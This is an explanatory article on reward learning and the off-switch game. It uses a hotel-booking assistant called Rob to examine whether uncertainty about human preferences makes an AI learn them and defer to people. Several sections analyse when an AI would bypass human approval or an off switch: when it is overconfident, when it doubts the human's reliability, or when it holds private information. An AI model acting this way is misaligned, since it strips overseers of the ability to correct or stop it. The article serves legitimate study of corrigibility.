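# Does uncertainty about human preferences guarantee that an AI will learn them?

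## Background: AI systems that learn what people want

Reward learning is the study of AI systems that infer what people want from what they say and do, instead of pursuing an objective that a programmer wrote down. These systems represent a person's preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Some systems commit to a single best guess at that function, while others assign probabilities to many candidates and update those probabilities as people make choices. Supporters of the second approach hope that the system will end up knowing what people want and will accept correction in the meantime.

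The case for AI systems that learn what people want starts from how written objectives fail. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two examples. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a vacuum robot in a standard AI textbook is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The flaw in each objective becomes obvious only when something pursues it competently. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a companion paper by the same four researchers, assumes that a person cannot write her preferences down correctly, however hard she tries.

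Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of both papers, calls the usual arrangement the "standard model": people supply the objective and the machine does the rest. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he accepts that this works on a simulated chessboard. In the real world he sees very little chance of anyone specifying an objective completely, and a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to gather resources and fend off interference. His alternative rests on three principles, which he sets out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

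1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell made a similar argument in October 2026, after OpenAI decided not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal. He also rejected the idea that alignment is a one-off job, after which people can leave the system to run by itself.

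### One choice by Alice

Suppose Alice has to spend a night in another city and leaves the choice of hotel to Rob, her AI assistant. Two hotels have rooms. The Station is cheap and loud, and the Garden is quiet and costs more. Rob must decide whether to book a room, and at which hotel, without knowing what Alice cares about.

Rob's designers have allowed for two reward functions. In one, Alice wants a low price, and the Station is worth 2 to her and the Garden 1. In the other, she wants quiet, and the Station is worth 1 and the Garden 3. An agent's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it regards as possible. Rob's has only two members, though a realistic one can have an enormous number. An agent's prior is the probability it assigns to each member before considering the evidence. Rob's prior is 70% for price and 30% for quiet.

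With no further information, Rob can only compare the average value of each option. The Station averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and the Garden averages 1.6, so Rob books the Station. An agent with one fixed reward function made of those two averages would do the same. As Russell points out, uncertainty about the objective doesn't change what an agent does when no further evidence about it can arrive, but it starts to matter when the agent can still learn more.

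Suppose Rob shows Alice both hotels and she taps the Garden. How much Rob can learn from that tap depends on how Alice chooses. If she always picks the better option, the tap rules out the price hypothesis, but if she taps at random, Rob learns nothing. An agent therefore needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each piece of behaviour or feedback is, given a reward function (statisticians call this the likelihood). *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows in its analysis of an assistance game that how much an observed action changes a robot's beliefs depends on the person's entire way of choosing, including what she would have done had her preferences been different.

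The most common human model is the noisily rational one, also called Boltzmann-rational. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that grows exponentially in their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build their account of reward learning on it. In its simplest form, with r(c) for the value of option c:

P(Alice picks c) = exp(β · r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′ open to her]

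Here β measures how reliably Alice picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the better one. *The Off-Switch Game* instead uses β for the noise level, so β = 0 there means perfect rationality.

With only two options the formula shrinks to:

P(Alice picks the Garden) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(Garden) − r(Station)]))

With β fixed at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies most work on pairwise comparisons. Each probability depends only on the difference in value between the two hotels, so adding 10 points to both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

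Jeon and colleagues offer one justification for the noisily rational formula. If we assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward on offer, the formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond that (the one with maximum entropy). A wider margin means a smaller β. The formula also implies that adding a third hotel to the list would leave the odds between the Station and the Garden unchanged, a property that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) links to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce.

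Bayes' rule combines the prior with the human model. Each hypothesis gets a new probability, proportional to its old one times the chance it gave to what Alice did:

P(r | choice) = P(choice | r) · P(r) / P(choice)

The result is the posterior, the agent's probabilities after it accounts for the evidence. Here is the calculation for the tap on the Garden with β = 1.

| What Alice wants | Value of Station | Value of Garden | Prior | Chance she taps the Garden | Prior × chance | Posterior |
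|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low price | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Quiet | 1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Rob's average is now about 2.2 for the Garden and 1.4 for the alternative, so a single tap has reversed the booking. Two more taps like it would bring the probability Rob assigns to quiet to 94%.

The size of this change depends heavily on β, which Rob's designers chose. If they had set it to 3, the same tap would have raised Rob's probability for quiet from 30% to 90%, but with β at 0.2 it would have reached only 36%. Rob cannot work out from one tap which setting is right.

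People can also reveal their preferences without choosing from an explicit list of options. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing an emergency stop as a choice to have the robot do nothing further rather than what it was about to do. A robot can also choose which questions to ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) gave a robot a prior that reflected which features of a task a person's earlier teaching had left unclear, and aimed its questions at those features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

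### Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and RLHF

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from rewards. For example, Rob might use two years of Alice's past bookings to infer what she valued when she made them. Early methods looked for a reward function that made the observed behaviour optimal. Many functions did, so the methods used a rule of thumb to select one. Bayesian versions, introduced in 2007, put an explicit prior on rewards and treat the person as noisily rational, much as in the hotel example. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe two persistent difficulties. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the algorithm needs a model of how preferences produce behaviour,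 although the real relationship is very complex.

IRL also leaves open what a robot should do with the reward function it has inferred. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the 2016 papers, gave an example on the podcast AXRP. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises the inferred reward will wash its own face and try to drink coffee, but the person wants the coffee to be ready when she has finished washing. An assistance game makes helping the person the AI's goal. It is a two-player model in which the human and the AI share the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function, and the AI starts with a prior over what it might be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues originally called this model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and that name is still common.

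The person in an assistance game also knows that the machine is learning from her, so she has a reason to teach it. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she ignores the effect on the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that applies IRL to this choice concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds almost equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

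For years researchers solved such games only in toy worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The task had more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions that human players needed. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool and doubted that current inference methods could track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need.

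Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons central to training large language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then show annotators pairs of the model's answers and record which one each annotator prefers. They use these records to fit a reward model, a function that predicts which outputs people will prefer. To fit it, they find the scores that make the recorded choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

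RLHF, as developers usually practise it, fits a single reward model, whereas assistance games and Bayesian IRL keep a probability distribution over possible rewards. Ordinary neural networks make point predictions, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, and an agent built on them has no measure of its own uncertainty. Laidlaw and colleagues see a practical drawback in this lack of uncertainty, since a system trained to produce a highly rated answer in a single turn has little incentive to ask what the user meant. However, all three approaches use the same noisily rational model of humans, so a fault in that model affects all of them.

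### Three claims to keep apart

The course page *Value Uncertainty* attributes the argument that uncertainty about the reward function "will guarantee safety" to some proposals, especially CIRL, and then lists obstacles to any practical guarantee. A phrase like that covers at least three separate claims.

One is that the posterior converges. As evidence comes in, Rob's probabilities stabilize and concentrate on one reward function, or on a few that fit the evidence equally well. This can happen whether or not Rob's beliefs are right.

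A stronger claim, and the only one that should be called convergence, is that the posterior settles on Alice's true preferences or on an equivalent reward function. Suppose Alice doesn't care about price or quiet. She wants to be near her sister, who lives around the corner from the Garden, so she taps the Garden every time. After five taps, Rob's posterior on quiet has passed 99%. His beliefs have settled quickly on something false, and on Alice's next trip he books a silent hotel across town from her sister. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks more generally whether RLHF or IRL, if run forever, would be sure to produce a good reward function.

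The remaining claim is that Rob defers to Alice, which means letting her decisions stand, even a decision to switch Rob off. Deference is a matter of conduct, and an assistant can defer to Alice without knowing her preferences, or know them without deferring. An assistant that has learned her preferences perfectly may expect to gain nothing from asking her, while one that knows very little may defer readily, provided it expects her to choose well. *The Off-Switch Game* attaches this condition to its result.

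Good performance does not establish any of the three. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over a long enough run, the human and assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, even when the person's preferences change from round to round. But the guarantee covers only the reward they earn. An assistant could meet it without ever identifying what the person wants, and it does not cover whether the assistant would accept a shutdown.

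The following sections test the claims one at a time. Deference comes first because the argument for it applies even before Rob has learned anything. That argument assumes only that a machine is unsure what a person wants and that the person can tell a good plan from a bad one.

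## The argument that an uncertain agent will defer

A machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist interference, including attempts to switch it off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This holds even for a machine with no survival instinct, as long as it has a goal and can foresee that being switched off could keep it from achieving that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to find out whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason to resist.

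### The off-switch game

The game has two players and one round. Suppose only the Garden still has a room, and Rob is deciding whether to book it for Alice. Let U be the booking's value to her, where no booking is worth 0. Alice knows U, but Rob has only a belief about it.

Rob moves first and has three options. He can book without asking, which stands for any action that bypasses human control, such as disabling an off switch. He can propose the booking and let Alice allow it or stop it. Or he can switch himself off. As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff:

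| Rob's move | If Alice would stop the booking | If Alice would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | U | U |
| Ask first | 0 | U |
| Switch himself off | 0 | 0 |

Rob's incentive to ask, written Δ, is the value of asking minus the value of his best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E[…] is the average under Rob's belief, and π(U) is the probability that Alice allows a booking worth U to her.

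The result depends on the link between Alice's answer and U. If she said yes with a fixed probability p, whatever she thought of the hotel, asking would be worth p · E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. Rob would therefore have no reason to protect such a switch.

Now suppose Alice is rational, so she allows the booking when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Asking and booking unasked then lead to different outcomes only when U is negative, and in those cases asking saves Alice from a loss. Asking and switching off differ only when U is positive, and in those cases asking gets her a gain. Rob's incentive is the smaller of these two advantages:

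Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

Neither term can be negative, so asking is never worse than the alternatives. If Rob thinks U could be either positive or negative, both terms are above zero and asking is strictly best. This theorem holds however confident Rob is, as long as he has some doubt.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell works through a hotel example in which Rob believes that U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adds a case in which Rob is more confident and believes that U lies between −10 and 90.

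| Rob's belief about U | Value of booking unasked | Chance Alice approves | Average U when she approves | Value of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 60% | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 90% | 45 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

Both versions of Rob ask, but the confident one gains only half a point by asking, so a small drawback to asking would be enough to stop him.

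### When Alice can make mistakes

Suppose Rob is certain that the Garden is worth 40 to Alice, and he knows that she turns down good hotels 1% of the time. Asking her is worth 39.6, so he does better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences will be willing to ask only if the person never errs. Even then, it gains nothing by asking.

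A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could not tell a real fault from a boring journey, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

Most people are somewhere between the toddler and the rational Alice. To cover them, the researchers use the noisily rational model, with β as the noise level:

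π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

An Alice of this kind seldom errs about a hotel she would love or hate, and often errs about one that hardly matters to her. If Rob's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, his incentive becomes:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event that Alice overrules whatever Rob would have done without asking. The first term is the benefit of the link between her answers and U. It grows with Rob's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which Alice becomes more likely to approve as the hotel gets better. The second term is the average loss from her overruling him if it were unrelated to U. When the first term is larger than the second, Rob asks Alice.

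Making a robot extremely uncertain about human preferences would lead it to ask more often but make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian posterior. Adding uncertainty beyond that point strengthens its incentive to ask but lowers the value it produces, and the value falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

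The formula above needs a normal belief and, for most purposes, a particular kind of noise. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replace these assumptions with five numbers. They are the probability p that the booking is good for Alice, the average gain g if it is good, the average harm h if it is bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that she answers correctly in the good case and the bad case. Booking unasked beats asking when:

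p · (1 − r₊) · g > (1 − p) · r₋ · h

The left side is the value of the good bookings Alice would stop, and the right side is the harm from the bad ones she would stop. Rob should ask as long as her vetoes prevent more harm than they cause.

Wängberg and colleagues overstate their case when they present this as a complete answer for any belief and any pattern of human error. The formula multiplies an average error rate by an average gain or harm, which is correct only if Alice is equally likely to err about every good hotel, and equally likely to err about every bad one. A noisily rational Alice doesn't meet this condition, and the formula's result for her is off by a large amount.

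### Why asking is not guaranteed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their theorem to an older one about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent can look at some free evidence before it chooses an act. Good's theorem states that looking first never lowers the expected value of the choice:

average over possible evidence of [value of the best act given that evidence] ≥ value of the best act without evidence

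Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the agent can still do what it would have done without looking. Averaged over all the possible evidence, that act is worth exactly what it was worth before. Looking therefore can't make the agent worse off on average, and it helps if some of the possible evidence would lead the agent to switch to a better act.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that learning doesn't change which options the agent has or how much it values them. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet the first two conditions.

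Neth points to decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because it gives so much weight to the risk of being misled. Agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also avoid information. One reply is that designers should not build such agents. Neth answers that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want assistants that share this attitude.

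The second condition is hard to meet because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. A capable agent would also realise that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that if an agent assigns any nonzero probability to such a failure, there is some decision in which it maximises expected utility by refusing free information. This result is enough to invalidate a proof, but it does not show how common these decisions are, and booking a hotel may never be one of them.

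Neth's other objection is more worrying, because it applies to an agent that meets all of Good's conditions. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε: she turns down a hotel she would like, or approves one she would dislike. Rob might mishear her. She might also be lying, fooling herself or answering strategically. For the confident Rob, asking is now worth:

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

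Booking without asking is still worth 40, so Rob does it once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Lowering the error rate doesn't solve the problem, because for any ε above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would not ask. Designers could try to make Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but Neth thinks this would severely impair him at any task that needs a realistic view of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

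The 1.2% figure depends on the assumption that Alice errs equally often about every hotel. If she is noisily rational instead, most of her mistakes concern hotels that make little difference to her, so they do less harm. With the same belief, from −10 to 90, Rob keeps asking until β reaches about 6.6, where Alice gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time. The five-number formula puts this threshold far too low, at a β of about 1.4, because it treats every wrongly rejected hotel as an average good one. To predict whether Rob will ask, a designer therefore needs to know which mistakes Alice makes as well as how many.

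### Wanting to know and letting Alice decide

Rob can satisfy Good's theorem and still not ask, because when he defers, he hears Alice's answer and also gives up the option of ignoring it. Good's theorem covers only hearing the answer, since it assumes that the agent keeps all its options.

If ε = 2%, deferring to Alice is worth 39.68, slightly less than the 40 Rob expects from booking unasked. Hearing her answer and then doing as he liked would also be worth 40, because he would book whatever she said. After a "no", he would still think it about 16% likely that she would enjoy the hotel. Weighted by those odds, the possible gain of 45 outweighs the possible loss of 5, so booking still looks worth about 2.8 to him. Rob stops deferring at exactly the error rate at which a "no" would stop changing his mind.

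One could reply that Rob is then right not to defer. If he has good reason to think Alice will like the hotel, and her "no" is more likely to make her miss a good stay than to save her from a bad one, requiring her approval makes her worse off on average. The toddler case shows that nobody wants an agent to defer to everyone at all times.

Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But people turned to uncertain agents because they could not write down a correct reward function, and a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down. If Alice can err, whether Rob asks her depends on his prior. The details of the prior hardly matter if she never errs, because he asks anyway.

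In the hotel example, Rob's willingness to ask depends heavily on his prior. If his belief runs from −40 to 60, he values asking at 18 − 26ε, where ε is Alice's error rate, so he asks as long as that rate is below about 31%. The more confident Rob stops asking at 1.2%. Suppose the wider belief is accurate, but the designers gave Rob the confident one, and Alice errs 2% of the time. Rob books without asking and expects to earn 40. His bookings are worth 10 on average, and asking would have earned about 17.5, but he cannot detect the mistake from his own calculations.

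Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. The stakes are higher than in the hotel case, where a bad stay lasts only a night. If the machine were confident enough and slightly doubted how reliably people report their preferences, it would go ahead without asking. Knowing that it asks on most other occasions would not be reassuring.

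Neth's argument removes the guarantee that an uncertain agent will defer, but it doesn't show that such agents will usually resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the off-switch theorem among the formal results that people cite to argue that shutdown need not be hard. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments that AI systems would be hard to shut down before they caused a catastrophe also need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

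### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, Alice knows everything relevant about the booking, but real assistants often know things their users don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues studied what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. They kept the human perfectly rational and gave both sides the same payoffs.

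In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
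| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. At worst, legacy code fails harmlessly and loses 1, so this plan earns 1.75 on average. This is the best plan available, and under it the AI acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

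Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI has no relevant information that the human lacks, there is an optimal plan in which the AI always asks, and that if the human has no relevant information that the AI lacks, there is one in which it never asks. But the AI does not always defer more as the human learns more. They show this with a second example, which has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

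| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the AI to ask every time and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If she can see the full number, she knows more, but the AI asks her less under the best plan. It runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, and she says no only on version 1.0. This earns about 1.33, whereas asking every time would earn at most 1.17.

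Because she can now tell version 1.0 from version 1.1, the pair can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, which they could not do before. To do this, the AI has to stop asking about type A. She can then infer from a question that the code is type B.

Better communication does not reliably solve the problem either. If the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, at least one optimal plan has it always defer. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding more can make it defer less. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), a longer version of the paper, gives examples of games in which one additional message takes the AI from always deferring to almost never deferring.

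These results prove only that such cases can exist, and Garber and colleagues ask how often they arise in practice. The human also gets a higher payoff in the game each time the AI skips the question. Whether she is actually better off depends on whether the payoffs capture everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues doubt that they always would, since a payoff function may be unable to express some human preferences.

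### Adding the learning step

In the games so far, Rob's initial belief is assumed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which he forms it. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player acts on it. Here the message is a set of Alice's choices between pairs of options. Rob uses these choices to update a prior over her utility function, and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer.

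The original conclusions mostly hold. If Alice is rational and Rob is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If she is imperfectly rational and Rob has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal. If she is imperfectly rational and he is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the probabilities and payoffs. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a fallible person.

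Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. The robots that kept an approximate posterior all made similar decisions, even when the approximation was crude. The researchers conclude that designers should not rely on models that give only point predictions.

They also examine what happens when answering a question burdens Alice. If the burden is even slight, a Rob who is certain of her preferences never asks, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain Rob asks only when the benefit outweighs the burden. In the hotel example, suppose a question causes Alice one point of annoyance. The confident Rob, who gains 0.5 by asking, books without asking, while the less confident one, who gains 8, still asks.

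One of their results partly answers Neth's worry about strategic answers. Alice has no incentive to deceive Rob, because he is trying to maximise her utility. They prove this for a person whose only limitation is that she can't tell very similar options apart, and leave repeated interactions with someone who makes random errors to later work. The result doesn't address mishearing or self-deception.

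In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues identify another way for Alice to seem unreliable. Suppose she cannot rank two options, perhaps because one is cheaper and the other is healthier, and Rob forces her to pick one. She may pick differently on different days. This looks irrational to Rob and weakens his reason to defer to her, even though her preferences contain no mistake.

### What Rob believes and what is true

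Each of these results describes what an agent will do given what it believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's initial belief is the actual distribution U is drawn from, and they leave wrong models to future work. Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the prior, which they concede is unlikely in real applications.

If Rob has a false belief about what Alice wants, a perfectly rational Alice can correct for it as long as he asks her. But a false belief can also remove his reason to ask. Suppose Rob is sure that the Garden is worth between 10 and 60 to Alice, when its true value to her is −20. He is certain she would say yes, so asking and booking without asking are both worth 35 to him, and Δ is zero. If asking has even a slight drawback, or there is even a slight chance that Alice errs, he will book without asking. This is consistent with the theorem,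 which guarantees a strict incentive to ask only for an agent that thinks the action might be bad.

Rob also learns little about Alice's preferences by asking. If his belief runs from −40 to 60 and a rational Alice says yes, he learns only that U is not negative. His estimate rises from 10 to 30, whether the true value is 3 or 55. He doesn't learn whether she likes the quiet or wants to be near her sister. The theorem gives him a reason to ask this one question, but it does not show that a long series of answers would bring his beliefs closer to the truth.

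## Checking the conditions for convergence

If Rob has finitely many hypotheses and four conditions hold, he will learn the truth from a long series of answers. A short proof gives these conditions and shows how fast he learns.

### A proof for finitely many hypotheses

Call Alice's true reward function r* and one of its rivals r. Alice makes a series of choices x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and each choice depends on her preferences but not on her earlier choices. After each one, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of r* against r by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what she did. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

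log-odds after n choices = log[P(r*) / P(r)] + [the sum over i of log(P(xᵢ | r*) / P(xᵢ | r))]

The first term comes from the prior and never changes. Each term in the sum depends on what Alice happens to pick. If she chooses as r* predicts, the average size of such a term is:

D = the sum over x of P(x | r*) · log[P(x | r*) / P(x | r)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood per observation that the rival loses against the true source of the data.

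D is never negative. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z = 1. Setting z to P(x | r) / P(x | r*) and averaging over Alice's choices gives −D ≤ 0, with equality only if the two hypotheses give every choice the same probability. If they differ on any choice, D is positive, and by the law of large numbers the log-odds grow roughly like n · D. This growth eventually outweighs any finite advantage the prior gave the rival, so the rival's probability approaches 0. Since there are finitely many rivals, the posterior on r* approaches 1.

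Suppose Alice picks the quiet hotel with probability 0.8 under the true hypothesis and 0.4 under the rival. Each quiet pick doubles the odds in favour of the truth (0.8/0.4), and each other pick divides them by three (0.2/0.6). The average gain is 0.8 · log 2 − 0.2 · log 3 = 0.335 nats per choice, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. If Rob starts with even odds, he makes this progress:

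| Choices observed | Odds for the truth after a typical run | Chance that the rival is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 to 1 | 12% |
| 20 | 800 to 1 | 3% |
| 50 | 19 million to 1 | 0.1% |

A bad prior only delays convergence. If Rob's prior gave the truth one chance in a million, he would need about 41 typical choices to get back to even odds. A rival hypothesis close to the truth causes a longer delay. If it predicted a quiet pick with probability 0.75 instead of 0.4, each choice would provide only about 0.007 nats of evidence on average, and reaching odds of 800 to 1 would take roughly 950 choices.

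### The checklist

Each step of the proof needs something to be true of Rob or of Alice:

1. The true reward function has positive prior probability. Otherwise its log-odds start at minus infinity, and no evidence can raise them.
2. No rival predicts exactly the same feedback. For such a rival D is zero, and its odds against the truth stay where the prior put them.
3. The human model is right. D is the average gain only if Alice really chooses with the probabilities that the model derives from r*. If she doesn't, the truth can lose ground with every choice.
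4. Informative evidence keeps coming.

When the first condition fails, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the real source of the data, as *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) explains. This is how Rob became 99% sure that Alice wanted quiet when she really wanted to be near her sister.

The third condition requires, among other things, that Alice's choices be independent. If she rebooks the same hotel out of habit, ten bookings may carry no more evidence than one, but a Rob who treats them as ten separate choices will still raise the odds after each booking.

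The fourth condition is about the total amount of evidence. When Rob asks different questions, D varies from one to the next. If there is a limit to how much any single answer can shift the odds, Rob's beliefs converge on the truth if the sum of all the D's is infinite. Suppose the first question yields 0.335 nats and each later one yields half as much as the one before. The sum is then only 0.67 nats, so even an endless series of questions would typically leave Rob with odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of the truth.

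Making Rob uncertain helps with the first condition, because a broad prior is more likely to include the truth. It does nothing for the second or third. It helps with the fourth only indirectly, by giving him a reason to ask.

### Why Rob's own confidence is no evidence

Most realistic hypothesis spaces are infinite. The number of points Alice assigns to quiet, for example, could be any number. Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem covers many such cases, and Miller (2018) gives a complete proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. If different hypotheses always predict different data, the true hypothesis is drawn from the agent's prior, and the observations are independent and identically distributed, then with probability 1 the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the truth.

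A Bayesian cannot expect to change his mind in a particular direction. Rob's probability that Alice would pay 50 more for quiet therefore equals the probability he expects, on average, to have after her next answer. A bounded quantity with this property (a martingale) must converge. From an endless series of answers, Rob also learns how often Alice makes each choice, and only the true hypothesis predicts those frequencies. His probability must therefore converge to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

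In Doob's theorem, "with probability 1" refers to Rob's prior. The theorem guarantees that the posterior converges for a set of hypotheses to which the prior gives probability 1, but it guarantees nothing for hypotheses outside that set. Suppose the designers had made Rob certain that Alice cares only about price. The theorem would still apply, and Rob would be sure he would learn her true preferences, but he would be right only if she did care only about price.

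Miller thinks this objection misses the point, since a well-chosen prior can guarantee convergence on a very large set. If the hypotheses have finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the set of exceptions has zero volume. But he concedes that even then, the theorem doesn't establish whether convergence holds at any given point. An outsider wants to know whether it holds for Alice's particular preferences.

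Doob's theorem also assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution, which isn't true if Rob varies his questions. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) extends the result to some such cases and gives an example where it fails.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot uses the theorem to criticize Bayesian agents, showing that they are just as sure of success on problems where they typically fail as on easy ones. Suppose Rob sees Alice's bookings one at a time and has to judge whether she will eventually stick to one hotel forever. Any finite record is compatible with both answers. Suppose also that Rob is open-minded, meaning that whatever he has seen, some further run of bookings would bring his probability for "yes" to at least a half, and some other run would take it below a half. By alternating such runs, someone could keep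 him switching between the two answers forever. Belot proves that sequences that keep Rob switching are typical, in a standard topological sense, yet Rob gives the set of all such sequences probability zero.

*Bayesian humility* replies that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. *Pride and Probability*, another reply, identifies several classes of problems in which convergence is typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not. These replies address whether a Bayesian may doubt that he will converge. They don't allow an outsider to use Rob's confidence as evidence, because Rob would be equally confident with a bad prior.

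### Infinite hypothesis spaces

An outsider who wants a guarantee that the AI will learn Alice's actual preferences needs its prior to meet a condition, which is mild in simple cases. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, note that if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, a Bayesian will learn their probabilities unless his prior excludes the true ones. For smooth families with a fixed number of parameters, the truth only has to lie in the prior's support, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

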